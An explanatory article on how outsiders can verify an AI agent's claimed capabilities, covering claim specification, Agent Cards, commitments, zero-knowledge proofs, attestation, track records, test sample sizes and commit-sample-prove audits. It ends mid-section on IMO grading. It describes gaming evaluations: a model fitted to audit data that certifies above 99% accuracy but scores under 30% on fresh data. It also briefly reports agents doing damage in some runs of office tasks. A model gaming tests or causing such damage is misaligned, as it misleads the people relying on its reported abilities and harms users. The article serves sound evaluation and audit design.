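# Verifying an AI Agent's Claimed Capabilities: Tests, Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Track Records

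## What it means to verify an agent's capability

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, with an AI model choosing the next step. The prompts, tools and control code that let the model act are called the scaffold. Verifying an agent's capability means establishing, from evidence that outsiders can check, whether the agent succeeds at the work its maker says it can do. The methods come from statistics, cryptography, secure hardware and the older market practice of tracking who delivers what they promise.

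Suppose a company advertises that its agent "fixes 90% of reported bugs in Python projects". A reader cannot tell from this which projects the company used or who picked the bugs. If the bugs came from public projects, the fixes were probably public too, and the model may have been trained on them. "Fixes" could mean that the project's automated tests pass afterwards, or that a maintainer read the change and accepted it, which is a harder standard. The 90% could be nine bugs out of ten or 900 out of a thousand, on the first attempt or on the best of twenty. The claim also doesn't establish that the company tested the same agent it sells. The company may have used a larger model or a longer time limit than customers get.

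A full capability claim states that a given agent succeeds at a given kind of task at a given rate under given conditions. Specifying all four makes the claim checkable, though it may still be false.

Advance evidence about an agent is most useful when a bad result is hard to spot or impossible to reverse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand tasks to one another, lists verifiability among the properties of a task. Someone who delegates a mathematical proof can have a computer check the result and need not trust whoever produced it, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. The paper also separates tasks whose effects can be undone, such as drafting an email, from those whose effects can't, such as sending it. Bug fixing falls in between. The buyer can run the tests and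 reverse a bad change, but tests miss things, and reading every change closely uses up the engineering time that the agent was supposed to save.

### The provider, the verifier and the relying party

The provider builds or runs the agent and makes the claim. It knows far more about the agent than anyone else, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the scaffold, the training data, and every test run, even those it chose not to publish. It has good reason to keep much of this private, since a rival could copy the weights and prompts, but it also has an incentive to hide failed runs because they hurt sales. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains what the provider withholds.

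The verifier, which checks the claim, may be an auditor, a buyer or another agent. It has to keep the test tasks secret, because a provider who sees them early can prepare the agent for exactly those tasks. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a study of cryptographic audits of machine-learning models, assumes that neither side trusts the other. It assumes that the provider may submit any model and any data that will get it through the audit, and that the auditor will follow the agreed procedure but learn whatever it can about the model. The procedure therefore has to protect the provider too.

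The relying party acts on the result of a check it did not do itself, as when a firm buys the bug-fixing agent because an auditor certified it. The firm knows things that neither the provider nor the auditor knows, such as what its own code looks like and what a bad change would cost, and it may not want to show that code to anyone. A relying party has to trust the verifier as well as the evidence, and an auditor whom the provider pays has a reason to be lenient. A buyer that runs its own trial avoids this problem because it is both verifier and relying party, but it bears the whole cost of the test.

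Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The person who delegates a task and the one who carries it out have different interests, and the one doing the work can withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users, but they expect that to change once agents act for many different owners whose objectives the other side cannot see.

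### How agents describe themselves

Agents from different companies already have standard ways to advertise what they do. The most widely backed is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for passing work between agents. Google released it in April 2025, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that more than 150 organisations now support it. Each agent has an Agent Card, a short machine-readable file that its provider publishes at a fixed address on the provider's website. Another agent reads the card to decide whether to send work.

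Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the card as a "self-describing manifest". The provider must supply a name, description, version and list of skills, with an identifier, name, description and keywords for each skill. Google Cloud calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", covering behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". The format has no field for a success rate, a test or a tester's name. It does allow a provider to put test results in an extension, but the agent at the other end would have to be able to read it. The card's "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its output. A client can check that in seconds by opening a stream, but has no comparable way to check a skill called "fix Python bugs".

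A2A also assumes that the other agent is opaque, meaning that the client cannot see its model, tools or memory. The client must therefore base much of its decision on the skills list, whose examples Ghumare describes as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

Providers can sign their cards cryptographically to protect against shadowing, an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which the work goes. A valid signature rules out such tampering, provided that the client checks it against the right key. As Ghumare points out, the client must still decide whether the organisation behind the key deserves the work. The signature identifies who made the claims on the card, but those claims may still be exaggerated.

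ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly), has a similar document called a registration file. It holds the agent's name, a free-text description, addresses where other agents can reach it, and an optional list of the kinds of trust it supports, such as "reputation" or "tee-attestation". The list names kinds of evidence but doesn't supply the evidence itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) likens the file to a public "passport", but the holder fills in this one. The ledger ties the file to the right agent, but according to Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, the protocol "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". For evidence of capability, the standard relies on separate registries for clients' ratings and independent checks.

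Agent Cards and registration files are therefore statements by the provider. They help users find an agent and hold the provider accountable for its claims later, but they contain only the claims, which a verifier still has to check.

### An advertised accuracy of 98.3%

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has documented a capability claim that nobody checked. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the Arizona company Workado advertised that its tool could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company aimed the tool at marketers, students and other writers. The tool was a classifier, not an agent, but the claim had the same form as the one about Python bugs.

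Students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On a mix of human and AI text from outside academia, the best accuracy the students measured was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

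The 98% and 53% figures that accounts of the case usually compare, as the FTC did in its press release, measure different things. The 98.3% is accuracy over all texts, human and AI, while the 53.2% is the share of AI texts that the model caught. The figure comparable to 98.3% is 74.5%. The 53.2% still matters a great deal to anyone who bought the tool to catch AI writing. If the 74.5% and 53.2% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts, so nearly all its mistakes were AI texts it failed to catch.

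The 98.3% figure was a real test result, but Workado advertised it for a kind of text on which nobody had obtained it, and the figures that contradicted the advertisement were online the whole time. The advertisements ran from November 2022 or earlier until about June 2024. The FTC proposed a settlement in April 2025 and later voted 3 to 0 to make the order final. The order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This is a sensible rule for any provider, but it binds only one company and came more than two years after the advertising began.

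### Two agents with no shared history

Regulators and auditors work over months, but agents that buy from one another may need an answer within seconds from a counterpart they have never dealt with. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is a new research centre devoted to this problem, with a £2.4m grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its partners are the University of Cambridge, the nonprofit SINE Foundation, the research group Ink & Switch and the startup Light Squares. The Cambridge computer scientist Martin Kleppmann described the plan in October 2026, and the centre published its announcement on 9 November.

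CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a new component supplier. A supplier's agent replies that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially sound. The production, emissions and financial records that could verify these claims are confidential, and the two companies have never traded, so neither has a reputation with the other. Human auditors currently verify such claims, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate in large numbers. It hypothesizes that cryptographic proofs would let these agents reach agreements they would otherwise miss.

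Cryptography alone proves only relationships between numbers, so facts about the world must come from a source the verifier accepts. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) gives the example of a company that claims to make low-carbon steel. The company downloads its bank transactions in a way that lets others confirm they came from the bank, and links each payment to an invoice. It can then prove that it bought hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke, without publishing its accounts. It must also prove that it is not reselling someone else's dirtier steel. The buyer still has to trust the certificate that identifies the bank's website, as Kleppmann acknowledges. The project has just begun, and its plans include experiments to measure how much such proofs help mistrustful agents agree.

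A claim about an agent's ability is harder to support in this way. The steelmaker's bank already has a record of its payments, but someone has to create a record of how often an agent fixes bugs, either by running a test or by logging real work.

### Commitments, proofs, attestation and track records

Four tools recur in attempts to produce such evidence, and each leaves the verifier with something to take on trust.

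A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data. The provider of the bug-fixing agent could make one by running the agent's weights and scaffold, together with a random number, through a hash function and publishing the result. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string. In the notation of Luck and colleagues, com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the hidden data and ρ the random number. A sound scheme is hiding, meaning com reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning the provider cannot feasibly find different data that fit the same com. The random number prevents an outsider from confirming a guess at m by computing the string. The verifier has to trust the underlying mathematics. A commitment does not show whether the agent is any good, and it does not by itself stop the provider from committing to one agent and serving another.

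A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover (here the provider) convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The statement is public. The witness is the private evidence that makes it true. For the bug-fixing agent, the statement might be "the agent behind commitment com solves at least 90 of these 100 tasks", and the witness would be the agent itself plus the random number ρ. Such a proof has to satisfy three conditions:

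- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with negligible probability. Luck and colleagues require a stronger form, in which a prover who convinces the verifier must actually possess a valid witness.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the witness.

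A standard example shows how all three can hold at once. A colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and the prover says that their colours differ. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover is right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty right answers, she is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

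A verifier who relies on a zero-knowledge proof must trust its mathematical assumptions and the software that implements it. She must also check that the proven statement is the one she cares about, which is easy to get wrong. Luck and colleagues built a model whose provider had seen an audit's test data beforehand. A proof could truthfully show that the model was more than 99% accurate on that data, but it scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

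Hardware attestation replaces the proof with a signed report from a chip. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier who checks the signature learns which program ran, and if that program was an honest test of the agent, she can believe the score it produced. She is then trusting the chip's maker to have designed the isolation well and guarded its keys, and trusting that nobody with physical access to the machine has broken in. (CCTI uses "attestation" more broadly, for any mechanism that binds data to its source.)

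A track record is a list of the outcomes of an agent's past work, with evidence for each. For the bug-fixing agent, it might list every bug that customers assigned to it, the change it proposed, and whether the maintainers accepted that change. A reputation score is a number computed from such a record or from clients' ratings. The verifier has to trust whoever wrote the entries, and to believe that they include the failures and that the clients were real, since one party can invent many clients. She also has to assume that the agent she is checking is still the one that did the work, and that her bugs resemble the earlier ones. A new agent has no track record, however capable it is, as with the supplier in CCTI's example.

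## Stating a claim that can be tested, and how many tasks the test needs

All four tools need a precise claim. With the version of the Python-bug claim below, the provider can't explain away a bad result by saying that the tester chose unusual bugs or stopped the agent too early. Its details are fictional, but a real claim would need an entry in every row.

| Part of the claim | The Python-bug claim, restated |
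|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's model as of 1 September 2026, running on the provider's own servers |
| Scaffold and tools | Release 3.2, with a command line and the project's existing tests but no internet access |
| Task population | Bugs that users report after 1 September 2026 in public Python projects with automated tests |
| Scoring rule | The maintainers' own test for the bug passes, and every test that passed before still passes |
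| Time and money | At most 30 minutes and $5 of computing per bug |
| Attempts | One submitted change per bug |
| Human help | None after the agent receives the bug report |
| Success rate and margin | At least 90%, with a test that would very probably catch a true rate below 86% |

The first row names the servers as well as the model because hosting companies sometimes limit how much text a model can take in, or store its weights less precisely to save money. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a testing network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different hosts may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities". Human help needs its own row because a person who clarifies a confusing bug report or restarts a stuck run does part of the work.

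Few published results come with this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the model-and-test combinations lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For agents, every combination lacked both an evaluation plan and stated limits. Across all models, 98.2% of combinations had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the threshold ignores how many tasks each organisation ran.

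### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

The best-known disagreement of this kind concerns OpenAI's model o3 and FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI developed with OpenAI's funding. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models solved around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025, just after o3's public release.

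OpenAI had disclosed part of the reason. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", as Gülen (2025) reported for the news site Dataconomy. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to work out an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's 10%.

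Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more test-time compute, or run the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, whereas Epoch used 290 from February 2025. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs and could not work out how much each difference contributed.

OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, that the o3 it released was also a different model from the December preview and had less test-time compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one, on a puzzle set where the preview had scored 76%, or 88% with more compute. However, the preview had been trained on 75% of that puzzle collection, so extra compute may explain only part of its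 lead.

Both FrontierMath scores can therefore be correct. A customer who read "o3, 25%" in April 2025 would have expected the product to match a result that only an unreleased model, with more computing power, had achieved. Knowing the model version, scaffold, budget or problem set would have alerted the customer to the difference, but the headline figure left out all four.

A claim about a FrontierMath score also needs to state which version of the test was used. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit per problem tenfold, to a million, because models kept running out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In June 2026, it corrected or removed the 42% of problems that were faulty, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

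### How many tasks a test needs

After settling the claim, the verifier has to choose how many tasks to run. Luck and colleagues give a rule that works for any agent and any kind of task that the verifier can score as a success or a failure. Let t be the highest error rate consistent with the claim, which for the bug-fixing agent is 0.10. The verifier draws n fresh tasks, meaning tasks chosen at random after the provider has committed to a final version of the agent, and measures the share that the agent fails. It accepts the claim if that share is at most t + d, where d is a margin chosen in advance. Without the margin, an agent with a true error rate of exactly 10% would fail the test about half the time by chance.

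The verifier can make two mistakes:

- It can reject a true claim. The true error is at most t, but the measured error comes out above t + d, so the measurement is too high by more than d.
- It can accept a claim that is badly wrong. The true error is above t + 2d, but the measured error comes out at t + d or lower, so the measurement is too low by more than d.

Either mistake requires the measurement to miss the truth by more than d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often that happens. For n independent tasks,

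P(|measured error − true error| ≥ d) ≤ 2exp(−2nd²).

Each mistake therefore has at most this probability. An agent whose true error lies between t and t + 2d may pass or fail, so a pass is evidence only that the error is at most t + 2d. To keep both risks at or below α, the verifier sets the right-hand side equal to α and solves for n. This gives n = ln(2/α) / (2d²), so halving the margin d requires four times as many tasks.

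For the bug-fixing agent, with its claimed error of at most 10%, the rule gives these results:

| Fresh tasks (n) | Margin (d) | Risk of each mistake, at most | Highest measured error accepted | True error that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.07% | 12% | 14% or less |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.07% | 11% | 12% or less |
| 500 | 0.061 | 5% | 16% | 22% or less |

The restated claim requires the 10,000-task test, because a true error of 14% is a success rate of 86%. With 500 tasks, a company could advertise a 90% success rate and pass the test, but its customers would have good evidence of only 78%.

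Luck and colleagues consider 10,000 tasks reasonable because datasets for ordinary machine-learning models often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. But at the limits in the restated claim, testing an agent on 10,000 bugs could take 5,000 hours of running time and $50,000 of computing, and somebody would first have to find the bugs and write a test for each. A zero-knowledge proof would require additional computing, typically more as the number of tasks grows. The ten public agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) contain between 45 and 607 tasks. At a 5% risk, the rule gives a margin of about 5.5 percentage points for the largest benchmark and 20 for the smallest.

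### Exact intervals

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50%, where results vary most. Results vary much less near 0% or 100%, so a verifier can use a smaller test there by calculating with the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of successes. To tell a true error rate of 10% from one of 14%, with a 0.1% risk of mistaking either for the other, a verifier needs about 9,500 tasks using Hoeffding's inequality and about 2,500 using the binomial calculation.

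The same distribution gives an exact interval for the true success rate. The usual 95% interval excludes any rate that would produce a result at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For 90 successes in 100 tasks, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%. With the same 90% score, it runs from 56% to nearly 100% for 10 tasks, and from 88% to 92% for 1,000 tasks.

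Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap in o3's scores. If OpenAI used the 180 problems, its score of 25% has a confidence interval of about 19% to 32%, which doesn't overlap with the interval of about 7% to 14% for Epoch's score of 10% on 290 problems.

If the interval straddles the claimed rate, the test hasn't settled whether the agent meets it. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, passes an agent only if the whole interval lies at or above the required rate. In the paper's example, 50 trials against an 85% requirement give an interval that starts at 78.9%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". This seems better than a plain pass or fail, but a provider that can keep retesting until it gets a pass will eventually get one by luck, so the claim should fix the number of tasks in advance.

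Tuning also uses up tasks. NAAIMES advises testers to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score. For a 500-task benchmark, that is 100 to 150 tasks, so the interval is again about as wide as it was for a score of 90 out of 100.

Testing a claim of near-perfect performance takes hundreds of tasks. If an agent's true success rate were 99%, it would succeed 299 times in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. A verifier who wants 95% confidence that the rate is above 99% therefore needs 299 straight successes, or 473 tasks in total if the agent fails one.

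A few clean runs are weak evidence of safety for the same reason. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeated office tasks with several agents and counted the runs in which they did damage. On many tasks Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did no damage in eight runs, but the 95% interval for its damage rate on such a task extends up to 37%. With 16 clean runs, it extends up to 21%. On a task that involved a change request, the model did damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after eight runs would see no damage about a quarter of the time.

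### Average success, reliability and best-of-many

Two agents with the same 90% success rate can differ in how consistently they handle the same task. One might always fix the same 90% of bugs and never fix the rest. Another might have a 90% chance of fixing any given bug each time it tries. If a customer sends either agent eight different bugs drawn at random, the chance that it fixes all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The agents' results differ when a job is repeated, as with a weekly invoice run. If each job is run eight times, the first agent succeeds every time on 90% of jobs, and the second does so on only about 43%.

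Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds on at least one of them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on τ-bench's retail tasks 61% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for the model, the eight-run figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, and a customer would want to know which tasks it could handle dependably.

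More recent agents still show the gap. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks five times, and 24 tasks were solved at least once, but only 12 of them every time. Some of the other 12 would have appeared solved in a single run.

Best-of-many scores instead rise with the number of attempts, because one success is enough. An agent with an 11% chance of fixing each bug per attempt will fix about 90% of them at least once in twenty attempts, so the company in the running example could advertise 90% for an agent that fails on most attempts. On one group of 48 data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% and all three times on 31%. In a contest between eight human teams on FrontierMath problems, crediting a problem if any team solved it also raised the human score, to about 35%. Epoch AI's *How well do humans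 perform on FrontierMath?* calls this a little too generous as a comparison with a model that had one attempt.

Scoring an agent on the best of many attempts is fair if something can pick out the good attempt. A provider could run its agent twenty times on each bug and use the project's tests to choose which change to submit. The tests then count as part of the scaffold, the time and money limits have to cover all twenty runs, and the scoring rule applies only to the change the customer receives. If the customer has to find the good attempt among the twenty, the customer is still doing much of the work.

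To estimate pass^k, a tester has to run each task at least k times and preferably more. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business workflows, ran 507 tasks 20 times each. If an agent succeeds on c of N runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N. The tester then averages over tasks. The estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes between agents on hard tasks.

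The right figure for the claim depends on how the agent will be used. Average success suits a team that reviews every bug fix before accepting it. Someone who leaves an agent to repeat the same job unattended needs pass^k, and perhaps a limit on how much the cost varies between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats cost variation as a separate kind of consistency.

### Why related tasks count for less

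The sample-size rule and the exact intervals both assume that tasks are independent, but in real test sets they often aren't. Suppose 500 bugs come from 20 projects, 25 from each. An agent that can't get one project's software to run may fail all 25 of that project's bugs for the same reason, and after the first failure the verifier learns almost nothing from the other 24.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1, which have a design effect of 3.4. The 500 bugs are then equivalent to about 147 independent ones,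 and the 95% interval around a 90% score widens from about ±2.6 points to ±4.9. The paper calls this kind of substitution of effective for actual sample size a first-order approximation, so it is better suited to planning a test than to certifying a result.

The loss of information can be far larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of a set of rules. Models tended to get all the questions from a rule right or all of them wrong, so the correlation between answers within a rule (ρ) averaged about 0.9. As a result, several thousand questions provided only as much information as roughly 130 independent ones. For a model that scored 75%, the confidence interval was ±7.5 points, compared with ±1.2 if every question were treated as independent.

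Repeated runs of one task form a group too. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses ρ for the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from the agent's inconsistency, and adding runs reduces only the uncertainty due to that inconsistency. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs on 100 tasks would give no more precision than one run on each of 200 independent tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and computed its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's five runs together. Intervals that treated every run as independent would typically have been about 1.5 times too narrow.

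A verifier with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend it on more tasks from more sources, unless the claim is about reliability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

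A customer with new bugs to fix needs the generalized success rate, but that rate applies only to the population of tasks the verifier sampled from. If the verifier measured it on public Python projects, its margin of error doesn't apply to a bank's private code.

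## Running the test: fix the agent first, then draw fresh tasks

The sample-size rule protects the verifier only if the provider has had no chance to fit the agent to the tasks. Luck and colleagues enforce this with a procedure they call commit-sample-prove. For the bug-fixing agent it would have three steps:

1. The provider sends the auditor a commitment, com = Commit(h; ρ), where h is the agent and ρ a random number.
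2. The auditor draws n bugs at random from the population named in the claim and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider runs the agent on those bugs and gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the agent behind com fails on no more than the agreed share of them. If the proof checks out, the auditor accepts the claim.

Luck and colleagues wrote the procedure for machine-learning models in general, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order for language models. If a model's weights are public, the provider doesn't have to hide them, but they must still be final before the auditor draws the tasks.

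A test can err by failing a model that meets the claim or by passing one that misses it by more than the agreed margin. By the theorem behind the procedure, if a random set of tasks rarely leads to either error, whatever the model, then the whole procedure errs about as rarely, even if the provider cheats in any computationally feasible way. The procedure also inherits the binding property of the commitment and the zero-knowledge property of the proof. For success rates, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the two error probabilities.

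The argument depends on the tasks being independent of the model, because Hoeffding's inequality treats the model as fixed and the tasks as random. For any one model, only a tiny share of the possible task sets would give a misleading score. But a provider who sees the tasks before settling on a model can look for one that scores far better on them than it would elsewhere, such as one that has stored the answers. Some such model always exists, and the inequality no longer applies to the score if the provider can choose the model this way. A provider who has to settle on the model first would have to guess which tasks the auditor will draw.

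The commitment guarantees that the provider fixed the model before the tasks were drawn. In the simplest case, com determines exactly one model. With most practical schemes, other models fit the same com, but nobody can feasibly find them. Luck and colleagues handle this by imagining that the provider has to repeat the proof on fresh tasks. Either it uses the same model again, which means that model performs well on fresh tasks, or it uses a different one and has broken the commitment.

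The model described earlier, certified at above 99% accuracy but below 30% accurate on fresh data, came from an audit that reversed this order. Most of the experiments behind those figures used decision trees, which classify data through a series of simple comparisons, and the tests on neural networks were preliminary. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much a language-model agent could gain from seeing its test early, though the argument for fixing the model first applies to any model.

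Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider who prepares for the audit in this way. Three of the six don't protect against it. The papers on the other three give too little detail to be sure, but they suggest using public datasets, which a provider would know in advance.

Luck and colleagues stress that the older proofs are technically correct. Each proves what its designers intended, usually how a model performs on one particular dataset, but an audit is supposed to show customers how the model will perform on data it has not seen. Even the three schemes that resist this kind of cheating cover only the data in the audit or the queries customers have already sent. This is sometimes easy to fix. One of the partly exposed schemes, which proves the accuracy of decision trees, gains the wider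 guarantee if an auditor uses it as the third step of commit-sample-prove.

Fixing an agent is harder than fixing a model, because many agents use models that other companies run. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes an agent from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that took a mathematics test in June 2026. The agent was built around OpenAI's ChatGPT and, when stuck, could consult a "council" that included Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its builders could commit to their own code but not to weights held by three other companies. At most, they could record each model's version and keep the time between commitment and test short.

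### Where the tasks come from

The tasks can become public eventually, but the provider must have no way of knowing them when it commits to an agent. An auditor can ensure this by keeping a set of tasks private or by waiting for new ones to appear.

Private task sets make it hard for outsiders to check the result. FrontierMath includes unsolved problems, and the programs that check solutions to them are private. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) objects that anyone with a solution has to buy access to have it checked, which limits reproducibility. Private tasks also stop being private once an auditor uses them to test an agent that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can keep a copy of every task.

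Luck and colleagues therefore think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data or reuses data that the provider has learned a substantial part of. In their experiments, a provider could gain from knowing only some of the audit data, so an auditor should not reuse a task once the provider has seen it. Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors keep gathering fresh data, audit continuously on what users send, or use secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Gathering fresh data is the simplest option for bug fixing, since users report new bugs every day.

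If tasks are dated, outsiders can check that they are fresh. MathArena, the evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Its team also arranged with the organisers of two undergraduate competitions, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer, to enter models' solutions officially in 2025. A model fixed before the competition can't have trained on its problems, although it may have trained on similar ones. The agent must also have no internet access during the test, because solutions tend to appear online soon after a competition.

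Competitions, however, have few problems. The Putnam has 12, and even if an agent solved all of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would extend down to about 74%. The Python claim allows a larger sample because it covers any bug that users report after 1 September 2026. The provider has to commit to a fixed agent by that date, and the auditor has to draw at random from the bugs reported afterward instead of picking interesting ones.

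A provider may also worry that the auditor will change the answers. *First Proof*, a series of tests built on mathematicians' unpublished research, dealt with this in its first round. The mathematicians posted their encrypted answers along with the ten questions and set 13 February as the date for releasing the answers (*First Proof*, 2026). The encrypted file worked much like a commitment, since nobody could quietly revise an answer after seeing what the AI systems produced.

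### Who runs the agent

That first round had no rules about how people could use AI on the problems, and nobody graded the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes it as an informal experiment in which the organisers published the problems and let anyone work on them for a week. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers then found it hard to tell how much of a solution the AI had produced alone and how much came from mathematicians who had guided it.

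For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They accepted only publicly available models, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the terms. The testers knew the systems as A, B, C and D, and the referees didn't know which system had written which answer, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The restriction to public models mattered because companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models in the first round, Scientific American reports. As with o3, a buyer needs the public model's score, even if it is lower.

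In the third batch, in October 2026, five systems each had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. Thirty experts reviewed the anonymised answers and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and none. With only ten problems, the gap between nine and seven is too small to rank the two leaders with confidence. The 95% intervals for their pass rates are 56% to nearly 100% for ProofCouncil and 35% to 93% for GPT-6 Astra. The second batch can't be added to enlarge the sample because both the problems and the scoring rules changed.

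These tests are hard to scale up. Contributors must solve each problem without publishing the answer, and experts must then read every attempt, including long, confident wrong ones. In the second batch, some systems cost almost $1,000 to run on a problem and still got it wrong. Auditors can run far more tasks in fields such as programming, where software can grade the attempts.

A tester who runs the agent through a company's public service still cannot see which model answered. Outside testers may also depend on the company for money. Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a third-party study of a public Google model. First Proof took unrestricted donations from AI companies, including Anthropic, which did not enter a model. A relying party should know about such funding, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

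### Who grades: two gold medals in 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that their model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Different people graded the two sets of proofs.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators had graded DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI chose its own panel of three former IMO medallists, who graded each proof independently and finalised the scores once all three agreed, according to a company statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

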